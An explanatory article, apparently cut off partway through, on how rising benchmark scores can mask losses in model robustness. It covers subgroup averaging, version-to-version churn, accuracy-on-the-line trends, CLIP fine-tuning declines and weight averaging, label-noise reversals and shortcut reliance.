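# How strong benchmark progress can mask declining robustness in trained models

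## What a benchmark score measures and how it can hide a loss

A benchmark is a standard test for machine-learning models, made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and report progress, usually as one average per test, called the headline score. Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not matter, or in ways that real use will bring. A new model may answer more test questions correctly than its predecessor but perform worse on unusual cases, reworded questions or data from a new source, and the average alone would not show this. How often this happens has to be measured, and much of the evidence people cite for it shows something else, such as a weakness that earlier models also had.

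### From task to score

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, meaning whether the final answer equals the reference answer. Nobody can observe the phenomenon directly. The score is evidence about it, and the quality of that evidence depends on how well the task represents the phenomenon.

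81% of the reviewed benchmarks use exact match at least in part, where each answer earns 1 or 0 and the headline score is the average. A model that solves 1,187 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K scores 90.0%.

*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two ways to interpret that figure. It can be read as benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test items themselves, or as generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions from which the items are sampled. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Only 16% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results, so readers cannot judge many small increases in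 score.

### How developers make a language model

Training runs in stages, each with a different target. In pretraining, the model learns from large collections of text to predict each next piece of text from what came before. The result is a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. Everything after that is called post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to sample prompts.

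Preference training is the next step in the standard recipe described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The model generates several responses to a prompt, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization, a related method that needs less compute, doesn't use a separate reward model.

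In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program instead of a human judge checks whether a numerical answer is right or code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the subject, stresses that reinforcement learning can only reshape attempts the model already makes.

None of these targets is robustness itself, so a model becomes robust in training only to the extent that the training examples happen to reward it. RLVR also optimizes nearly the same quantity that a test like GSM8K reports, the share of answers that a program marks correct, so a rise in such scores after RLVR is expected. Researchers can compare a model before and after each stage. Outside the laboratory, however, this is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* observes that developers rarely run the pipeline just once and instead keep revising the preference data and reward models.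 Someone who compares two released models can therefore seldom attribute a difference to one stage.

### Robustness and its neighbours

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) borrows its definition of robustness from an international standard: a system is robust if its performance stays at the same level "under a variety of circumstances". This leaves open which circumstances, and how closely performance has to hold. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, fill both gaps. They call the thing that should stay stable the target, T, and the thing that changes the modifier, M. The target is robust to the modifier, within a domain D of changes and up to a tolerance α, if

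for all m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here do(M = m) means setting the modifier to the value m, and d is the distance between the target's ordinary value and its value after the change. For a model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, T might be its accuracy, M the make of X-ray machine, D the makes that a certain group of hospitals owns, and α two percentage points. The same model could meet that standard but fail badly when M is the patients' age. The claim that a model is "less robust" is therefore incomplete unless we specify to what, over what range and by how much.

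Capability is what a model can do under test conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability is independent of reliability, which it treats as including robustness, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be dependable within its range. The paper uses "safety" narrowly, to mean how bad the consequences are when a system fails. A model that rarely fails, but deletes a database when it does, is robust in one respect but unsafe in this sense.

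Sources disagree on whether resistance to deliberate attack is a kind of robustness. Freiesleben and Grote count it as one, NIST classifies it as security, and Rabanser and colleagues leave it out. An attacker searches for an input that makes the model fail. For instance, adding noise too faint for a person to see can make a classifier call a harmless mole malignant. Typing errors and new scanners involve no such search, so how well a model handles them is weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attacker. Robustness here means stability under ordinary changes like these and excludes resistance to attack.

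### Four patterns that look alike

Four findings can lead someone to say that a model is less robust than its score suggests, and each requires different evidence. The examples below are invented.

| Pattern | Example | Comparison required |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute decline | The headline score rises from 88 to 91 while accuracy on misspelled questions falls from 80 to 74. | The same robustness test on two models, or on one model before and after a training stage |
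| Lag | The headline score rises from 70 to 90 and accuracy on misspelled questions from 60 to 65. | The same robustness test and the same benchmark on successive models |
| Unmeasured weakness | A model with a score of 90 gets only 60 on misspelled versions of the questions, which nobody had tried before. | One model, with and without the change |
| Inflated score | A model scores 90 on a public test and 78 on fresh questions of equal difficulty, because it met the public ones in training. | The public test against an equivalent new one |

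Only the first of these is a loss, because an unmeasured weakness may have been present in the earliest models of the same kind and may be smaller in later ones.

Whether robustness has declined or only lagged also depends on the measure. In the lag example, accuracy on misspelled questions rose by five points, but it fell from 86% to 72% as a share of accuracy on clean questions. Rabanser and colleagues score robustness with a ratio of this kind, accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The ratio is useful because it separates how steady a model is from how accurate it is. But the ratio alone can show a decline for a model that answers more questions correctly in both conditions, so a claim of decline should come with both accuracies.

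### How an average can rise over a loss

Suppose a test has 900 common cases and 100 rare ones, and a developer replaces an old model with a new one.

| Cases | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Common (900) | 810 right (90.0%) | 864 right (96.0%) |
| Rare (100) | 80 right (80.0%) | 50 right (50.0%) |
| All (1,000) | 890 right (89.0%) | 914 right (91.4%) |

The headline score rises by 2.4 points while accuracy on rare cases falls by 30. This is an absolute decline, since both models were scored on the same test. Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the test, so the six-point gain on common cases adds 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points and the loss on rare cases subtracts only 0.1 × 30 = 3. Accuracy on rare cases would have had to fall to 26% to cancel the gain on common cases.

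Whether the new model is better in use depends on what share of users' cases are rare, which the test does not measure. The new model gets more answers right overall until that share reaches one in six, beyond which the old model does better. The evidence for the loss on rare cases is also stronger than the evidence for the gain in the headline score. If we treat the results as independent samples, the loss is more than four times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), while the gain is less than twice its own.

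Medical imaging provides real examples. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that overall measures concealed. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes a chest X-ray model that was substantially worse at recognizing a collapsed lung when the image showed no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so patients without one most need the diagnosis. Both findings describe models at one point in time, so they show unmeasured weaknesses. Showing a decline would require running an earlier model on the same subsets. Someone also has to think of the rare group and label it before anyone can compute a model's accuracy on it, a step the invented example takes for granted.

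Splitting the test into groups does not reveal losses that are offset by gains on other questions in the same group. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts "negative flips", questions that an old version answers correctly and its successor gets wrong. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, two generations of an open model family, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. But the new model got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly, so it must have gained roughly 430 correct answers on other questions. On GSM8K, the same update lost only 31 of 1,196 correct answers.

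The old model did not know the answers to all of those 365 questions. It had answered well under half of the test correctly, no doubt partly by luck, and Sheng and Lu found that flips on multiple-choice tests cluster where the old model had low confidence. To account for luck, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. More than half were so easy or so hard that they left little room for change. Of the rest, the updated Qwen model did reliably better on 47% and reliably worse on 39%, for a net gain of 2.8 points. Comparing single answers, as Sheng and Lu did, missed 42% of the questions where performance had changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those where it had not. So the churn is real, but a single run measures it only roughly. Churn is a loss of robustness only if the lost questions have something in common. Cacioli's breakdown by subject hints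 that they do, since the Qwen update did worse in law and an update of Meta's Llama model did worse in physics. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, report that gains and losses also offset each other within a single model when irrelevant text precedes the question.

Often nobody has measured the property that got worse. Most benchmarks use clean text, and *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for adding typing errors and rewordings, points out that such tests can rank a more fragile model above a more stable one. Exact-match scoring ignores confidence, so calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can worsen without changing the score. The score also does not distinguish an answer based on understanding from one based on a shortcut, a cue that works on the test but fails elsewhere. Averaging also hides how consistent the results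 are on each question. NIST gives the example of two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. The models' results on any one question were fairly consistent for word problems about tables but less so for logical fallacies.

Finally, test questions or close copies of them can leak into the training data. Memorized answers then raise the score and can hide a decline in ability. A model that loses two points because its ability has declined and gains five from memorized answers will score three points higher.

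### The argument in premises

The general case for worry has a simple form:

1. Developers select models and training methods by their headline scores.
2. Some changes that raise a headline score make the model less robust.
3. The headline score does not show that harm.
4. Therefore progress on benchmarks can mask a decline in robustness.

Premise 1 would be false if developers routinely rejected higher-scoring candidates because they did worse on robustness tests or in trials with users. Sheng and Lu write that people judge a release almost entirely by its average accuracy, but they offer this as background, not as a finding.

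Premise 2 would be false if whatever raised the score also raised robustness or left it unchanged. NIST's framework says that accuracy and robustness "can be in tension" but gives no example. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same group as Rabanser and colleagues, warns that a more accurate model may be equal to or worse than its predecessor in consistency, robustness or calibration. Overall, however, reliability improves slightly in the group's data, so it lags behind accuracy, whereas Premise 2 requires cases of absolute decline.

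Premise 3 depends on the benchmark and on the size of the loss. It fails when the test contains enough of the affected cases to lower the average. In the example above, with the same accuracies, the score would have fallen if more than one in six test cases had been rare.

Premises 2 and 3 are enough to show that benchmark progress can mask a decline in robustness, because that conclusion requires only one change for which both hold. Premise 1 gives a reason to expect more than one such change. If developers choose changes by the score, they will tend to keep harmful ones along with harmless ones, and the losses may add up from release to release. Showing that benchmark progress usually masks a decline would also require showing that most changes that raise scores are harmful.

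## When higher test accuracy does and does not carry over to new data

The best evidence against the worry comes from image recognition, where researchers have scored thousands of models on two kinds of test data. In-distribution data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution data come from a different one, such as another hospital or a later year. On many pairs of test sets, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Where this pattern holds, a developer who selects models by headline score also gets the ones that do best on new data, so Premise 2 fails for this kind of robustness. The pattern does not hold everywhere, and one common training step can severely disrupt it.

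### Accuracy on the line

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and for years it was the main benchmark in computer vision. Developers had been choosing models by their scores on the same test images, so their progress might have been specific to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues checked this by collecting a new test set, ImageNet-V2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed nearly the same, and gains on the old test came with slightly larger gains on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of reusing the old test.

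In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked how far this pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and scored each on an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution test set. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points often fell almost exactly on a line.

| Training data | New test data | R² of the line | Models |
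|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) | CINIC-10 (same classes, different image source) | 0.991 | 949 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras at new sites | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new sites | 0.536 | 63 |

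R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. Miller and colleagues also varied model size, training time and the amount of training data on several of these pairs, and each change moved models along the line but not off it.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues fit

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

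where Φ⁻¹, the probit function, converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: the point with that share of the curve's area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the top of the scale, where each further point is harder to gain, so that the step from 84.1% to 97.7% counts for as much as the step from 50% to 84.1%.

### Effective robustness

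If better models do better on new data anyway, high accuracy on new data does not make a model unusually robust. Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes the part that ordinary accuracy already predicts. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, write it as

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

Here β is the trend fitted to models trained only on the original training data, and ρ is how many percentage points model f's accuracy on the new data is above that trend.

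In an invented example, the trend has a = 0.7 and b = 0. A model with 84.1% accuracy on the old test has a probit value of 1, so the trend predicts a value of 0.7 on the new test, or 75.8%. If the model gets 80.0%, its effective robustness is +4.2 points. A stronger model with 97.7% on the old test has a probit value of 2, so the trend predicts 1.4, or 91.9%. If that model gets 90.0%, its effective robustness is −1.9 points. The second model is ten points more accurate on the new data but has lower effective robustness, so this measure should be interpreted with the same caution as the ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use.

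### Why there is a line, and what would break it

Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which the line appears. Each image is a list of d numbers, and the images in the two classes scatter around the points +μ and −μ with spread σ. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights θ, adds the results, and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), so its probit accuracy is θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

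Now let the data change. The class centres shrink by a factor α, the spread grows by a factor γ, and the centres also move a distance β in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new values gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every model. The last term depends on how closely the model's weights align with the direction of the change. For a random direction in d dimensions, this alignment is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 when d is 100,000, so the last term is nearly zero and every model falls very close to the line.

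The result therefore depends on the change in the data being unrelated to what the model learned. Miller and colleagues point out that if someone picks the direction of the change with knowledge of the models, the last term can be large and can differ from model to model. The result also depends on the spread of the data keeping its shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 with ordinary noise, equal in all directions, and 0.93 with noise that had the same pattern of variation as the images.

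The linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can also fail on real data. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue slides, and the out-of-distribution slides come from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs. Higher in-distribution accuracy on this dataset hardly helps predict accuracy at the new hospital, though it isn't a sign of lower accuracy there.

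### Fine-tuning CLIP: a clear absolute decline

CLIP is an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions from the web. It can classify images zero-shot, meaning without further training, by comparing a picture with a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and choosing the closest match. According to Wortsman and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP was the first method to show substantial effective robustness on all five standard test sets derived from ImageNet. Developers who want higher accuracy on a particular task usually fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled examples.

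*Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies for ViT-B/16, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The last column gives the accuracies with a remedy described below.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Change | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3% | 80.7% | +12.4 | 81.7% |
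| ImageNet-V2 (re-collected photographs) | 61.9% | 70.4% | +8.5 | 72.8% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 77.6% | 64.0% | −13.6 | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 45.1% | −3.2 | 53.9% |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 54.0% | 49.1% | −4.9 | 57.3% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that an older network got wrong) | 50.1% | 35.2% | −14.9 | 52.2% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 58.4% | 52.8% | −5.6 | 63.0% |

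Accuracy on new data fell in absolute terms, so the decline does not depend on which robustness measure is used. The only shifted set on which accuracy improved was ImageNet-V2, which Recht and colleagues built to be as similar to ImageNet as possible. A developer who checked fine-tuning only against that set would have seen an 8.5-point gain and concluded that the improvement carries over to new data.

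Fine-tuning often lowers accuracy on shifted data, but not always. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned six large pretrained models, and average accuracy on the five shifted sets fell for four of them. It fell from 73.3% to 68.6% for a larger CLIP model and from 84.1% to 76.3% for BASIC-L, a similar model from Google. Average accuracy rose slightly for Google's ALIGN (74.6% to 75.0%) and by 4.5 points for an image model that Google had pretrained on a large labelled collection. However, ALIGN's accuracy on ObjectNet, one of the five sets, fell by 6.2 points. A model with poor zero-shot accuracy also has little accuracy to lose. On satellite images, for example, fine-tuning raised CLIP's in-distribution accuracy from 28.0% to 73.3% and its accuracy in the worst out-of-distribution region from 23.8% to 46.0%.

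#### Why fine-tuning does this

Fine-tuning on ImageNet adjusts the model's weights to reduce errors on ImageNet photographs, which does nothing to ensure that the model can still recognize a sketch. Kim and colleagues cite an explanation from Kumar and colleagues (2022), who found that fine-tuning can distort what a model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning changes the features that the network extracts from images like those in the new training data, but it changes the features of other kinds of image much less. The final layer, which turns features into an answer, adapts to the changed features, so it no longer suits the other images.

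Results from Wortsman and colleagues fit this account. When they trained only the final layer of ViT-B/16 and left the feature extractor alone, ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.4% to 79.9% and average accuracy on the shifted sets fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. When they trained the whole network, ImageNet accuracy reached 81.3% but the shifted average fell from 58.1% to 53.8%. Changing the feature extractor thus added 1.4 points on ImageNet but caused most of the loss on the shifted sets. However, training only the final layer cut CLIP's accuracy from 95.8% to 66.5% on YTBB-Robust, a test made from video frames.

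The same experiments bear on Premise 1, because they show that choosing training settings by the headline score can lower accuracy on shifted data. Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Models trained at two different rates differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets. Raising the rate from very low to moderate improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by 8, so a developer who looked only at ImageNet would have chosen the higher rate.

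#### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues propose a remedy called WiSE-FT. After ordinary fine-tuning, they mix the two versions of the model, weight by weight:

θ = (1 − α) × θ_zero-shot + α × θ_fine-tuned

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. They recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the data the model will be used on. For ViT-B/16, this setting raises average accuracy on the shifted datasets to 63.0%, above both the original and the fine-tuned model, and ImageNet accuracy is also slightly higher than with fine-tuning alone. On the video-frame test, it recovers most but not all of the lost accuracy, reaching 89.7%. The method needs no extra training, and the mixed model takes no more compute to run.

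It's surprising that this works, because averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a model no better than chance. But the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and the two seem to lie in the same region of good solutions, so accuracy stays high along the straight path between them. Wortsman and colleagues also found that the two models make different mistakes and that each tends to be more confident where it is more accurate, which is ImageNet for the fine-tuned model and most of the shifted sets for the zero-shot model. A mixture's predictions can then favor the more confident model. They demonstrated this for models with a retrained final layer, where averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs. It is less clear why averaging works for whole networks.

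Other fine-tuning methods also help. Training the final layer first and then the whole network, as Kumar and colleagues suggest, gives 81.7% on ImageNet and 60.3% on the shifted sets. Kim and colleagues reach 82.0% and 64.8% by adding small trainable modules to a frozen model and averaging in a similar way. So the decline comes from the usual way of fine-tuning, and developers can raise the ImageNet score without it. But they would need to test on shifted data to detect it.

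### When fitting wrong labels reverses the trend

Fine-tuning compares a model with its earlier self. A different kind of failure occurs when the whole trend across models reverses, so that those with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have lower accuracy on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that errors in the training labels can cause this. Their explanation also involves nuisance features, which are properties of the input that are irrelevant to the task. In outline, it goes as follows:

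1. Some training labels are wrong. The relevant features point to the true label, so a model can reproduce a wrong label only by giving weight to something else.
2. The model trains until it fits every label, including the wrong ones, and in doing so gives small weights to many nuisance features.
3. On in-distribution test data these small effects do little harm overall, and accuracy can keep rising as the training set grows.
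4. In the new data the nuisance features have shifted, and on average the shift runs against the model's weights.
5. The small effects now add up. Once their sum exceeds the model's margin, meaning the amount by which its total favoured the right answer, the answer flips.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Let n be the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ be the average push against those weights, σ the random variation in each feature's shift, and C the largest margin among inputs that the classifier labels positive. If C is smaller than nτγ, the probability that the shift flips a positive answer is at least

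1 − exp(−n(τγ − C/n)² / 2σ²M²)

Suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1, γ is 0.5, σ is 1 and C is 4. The formula then guarantees an error rate of at least 39% with 100 nuisance features and more than 99.9% with 200, even though no single feature matters much. The error is this high because of the shift's direction, as in the last term of the equation from Miller and colleagues. A shift unrelated to the weights would mostly cancel out.

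More training data can make a model less robust when some labels are wrong. At the same error rate, a larger training set contains more wrong labels, and the model needs more nuisance features to fit them. In a simulation, Sanyal and colleagues found that in-distribution accuracy rose with the size of the training set whether or not the labels contained errors, but out-of-distribution accuracy fell with size when the labels contained errors.

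They then tested the idea on satellite images with 30 categories. They used a version of the data in which the region of the world was linked to the label, so a model could use region as a shortcut, and they corrupted labels with probability 0.5. They trained more than 400 networks of different types, widths and settings. Among networks that fitted the corrupted labels completely, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Among those trained on clean labels, the relation was positive, even though the shortcut was still there. The relation was also positive, though weaker, among networks that saw the corrupted labels but did not fit them completely, because they were narrower, stopped training early or had stronger penalties on large weights.

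The reversal thus needed the shortcut, the wrong labels and a complete fit to the training data together. A corruption probability of 0.5 is extreme, and in a similar experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the trend stayed positive when label noise was low. Sanyal and colleagues argue that these conditions are natural, since large data sets collected from the web contain labelling errors and modern networks can fit them. A reversal is therefore possible in practice, but the experiments don't show how often ordinary training meets all three conditions strongly enough to cause one.

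### Reversals inside a positive average

A positive trend on a whole test set can hide a negative one on part of it, just as an average can rise despite a loss on rare cases. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun and colleagues (2022) measured how the chance of a correct answer on each test image changes as models get better overall. It rises for most images but falls for some. They collected images for which it falls from CINIC-10, the same collection on which Miller and colleagues found a nearly perfect positive linear trend. On the resulting test set, CIFAR-10-Neg, models with higher CIFAR-10 accuracy do worse. The images are correctly labeled, so these models are making more mistakes, not being marked wrong because of bad labels.

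In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such subsets in several standard benchmarks with a method called OODSelect. For each benchmark, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models on the in-distribution data and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each model got right. They then looked for the subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest correlation with in-distribution accuracy. There are too many subsets to try them all, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to lower the correlation. A penalty keeps the sum of the weights near the chosen subset size.

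For each benchmark, the table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, computed here after the probit transformation, measures how closely models follow a straight line. A few extreme models can affect it strongly. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models.

| Out-of-distribution test set | Correlation on all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
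|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
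| Wildlife cameras at a new site | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

On the full set of chest X-rays, accuracy rises with the in-distribution score, but on 77% of them it tends to fall, so the improvement must come from the remaining 23%. The reversal is stronger in smaller subsets. On 30,000 of the X-rays, the correlation between accuracy and the in-distribution score is −0.99.

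The results are weaker elsewhere. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlation doesn't change their conclusions, but the rank correlation is positive for the sketches and the slides from hospital 5, so a minority of unusual models probably produced the negative figures. Only the X-ray subset contains more than half of its test set. In one version of the abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive trend is "often" an artifact of combining unlike examples, but in the conference version they write only that it "can be" one. Their table supports the weaker wording.

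#### Would such subsets always turn up?

Even if models made their mistakes at random, a search through thousands of images would turn up a subset on which better models do worse. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues divided the models into separate groups, using 60% to choose the examples, 20% to tune the method and 20% to compute the reported correlations. If the negative trend came only from chance errors in the first group, it should have disappeared in the last. It persisted, and on the X-rays it also held, though more weakly, when the groups contained different types of network. So the reversal on the X-rays reflects how models trained on these data treat those images.

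Selection and testing use different models but the same images. To expect the same failure on next year's patients, we would need to know what the selected images have in common. There is some evidence of this for the X-rays, where the subset differs from the full set in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices. A label for certain conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) also applies to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. These differences are statistically significant but modest. For ordinary photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues asked other AI models to describe what set the subsets apart, and the descriptions were inconsistent.

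Mislabelled images are a more serious difficulty. The better a model is, the more often it gives the true answer to a mislabelled image and is marked wrong. Such images produce a negative trend by themselves, and separating the models into groups doesn't help because the trend appears in every group. To check for this, Salaudeen and colleagues took the images that models misclassified most often, which should include many of the mislabelled ones, and found correlations near zero in most cases. But the correlations were between −0.22 and −0.44 for the 2,500 to 15,000 most misclassified X-rays, and as low as −0.51 for the slides from hospital 5. Label errors could therefore explain part of the reversal on those two sets. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article for MIT News, reports that the researchers "separated out" the most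 misclassified examples. The paper uses these as a comparison group, which is different from removing them from the selected subsets. CIFAR-10-Neg is better evidence on whether the reversal can occur without label errors, because its labels are correct, although it consists of small images in ten classes.

The MIT article also quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. That range matches the subset sizes in the paper. However, a correlation of −0.3 or −0.46 is a loose tendency across hundreds of models, so the top model doesn't necessarily come last. A correlation also doesn't show how many points of accuracy the better models lose, and even a strong negative correlation can occur when the drop is small.

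#### Do the standard benchmarks test for the right thing?

Researchers have designed many training methods to stop models from relying on shortcuts, but none consistently beats ordinary training on the standard benchmarks for out-of-distribution accuracy. One possible explanation is that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. In a separate 2025 paper, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks are misspecified. A shortcut that works in both the old and the new data raises accuracy on both, so models that use it lie on the usual upward line, and their scores don't distinguish them from models that do without it. Testing for shortcut reliance requires new data in which the shortcut fails, and on such data a strong upward line should not appear. Most popular benchmarks show that line, so by this argument they are poor tests of shortcut reliance.

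Wenzel and colleagues (2022) argue instead that a correlation isn't spurious if it persists in the new data as a whole. That seems right for someone who cares about average accuracy and will use the model on data like the new test set. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that people in the affected subset still get worse results, however good the average is. Both points can be true, since one concerns average accuracy and the other concerns accuracy within a subset. But if researchers follow the advice to prefer benchmarks without a positive line, they can no longer use those benchmarks to estimate how common reversals are, because the benchmarks' makers will have picked them for showing one.

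Most of this evidence concerns models trained on one data set for one task. Multimodal models, which handle both images and text, learn from much broader collections. When Salaudeen and colleagues scored such models zero-shot, accuracy on the selected subsets rose with accuracy on the original data, with correlations from 0.62 on the VLCS photographs to 1.00 on the tumour slides. They warn against reading this as robustness. The models had not trained specifically on either set, so both may have been new to them, or both may already have been in their training data. In either case, the selected images are ones that mislead models with a particular training history. To find out whether a newer multimodal model has reversals of its own, researchers would have to repeat the selection with models of that kind.

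## Shortcut reliance: correct answers for reasons that do not transfer

A model can do worse on new data because it relied on a shortcut. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but is not part of the task and can fail elsewhere. A new model could raise its benchmark score by relying on shortcuts more. Most studies of shortcuts test models at one point in time, so they show that the weakness exists but not whether it is growing.

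### How shortcuts differ from other cues

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the skin around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may predict cancer better than the lesion's colour and outline do, but it is still a shortcut, because it appears only after a doctor has made the judgement the model is supposed to make.

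| What the model relies on | Training examples | New examples, same source | Examples from a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate cue (the lesion's outline) | Works | Works | Works |
| Shortcut (ink) | Works | Works | Can fail |
| Overfitting (chance patterns in particular images) | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Memorized answer | Works | Works only if the question leaked | Works only if the question leaked |

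Shortcuts recur in any data from the same source as the training images, so a model that relies on them can still score well on an ordinary test set. Such a test set does catch overfitting, because chance patterns in the training images don't recur in new ones.

### A worked example: the hospital marker

Suppose a model can diagnose pneumonia from X-rays using either the patient's anatomy or a marker printed on the film. Anatomy gives the right diagnosis for 85% of scans in every hospital. The marker gives the right diagnosis for 95% of scans in the training hospitals, because the wards with most of the pneumonia patients there use their own marker. In a new hospital, the marker gives the right diagnosis for only 50% of scans.

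| Model relies on | Training hospitals (the benchmark) | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 85% | 85% |
| Marker | 95% | 50% |
| Effect of switching to the marker | +10 points | −35 points |

This is an absolute decline, even though the benchmark score rises. Using both cues does not prevent it. Assume that half the patients have pneumonia and that the two cues err independently. In the training hospitals, the cues disagree on 18.5% of scans and the marker is right in 77% of those disagreements, so the most accurate rule there is to always follow the marker. In the new hospital, the marker is right in only 15% of disagreements.

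#### Why training prefers the marker

Let each cue equal +1 when it points to pneumonia and −1 when it does not. The model computes

z = w_marker × marker + w_anatomy × anatomy

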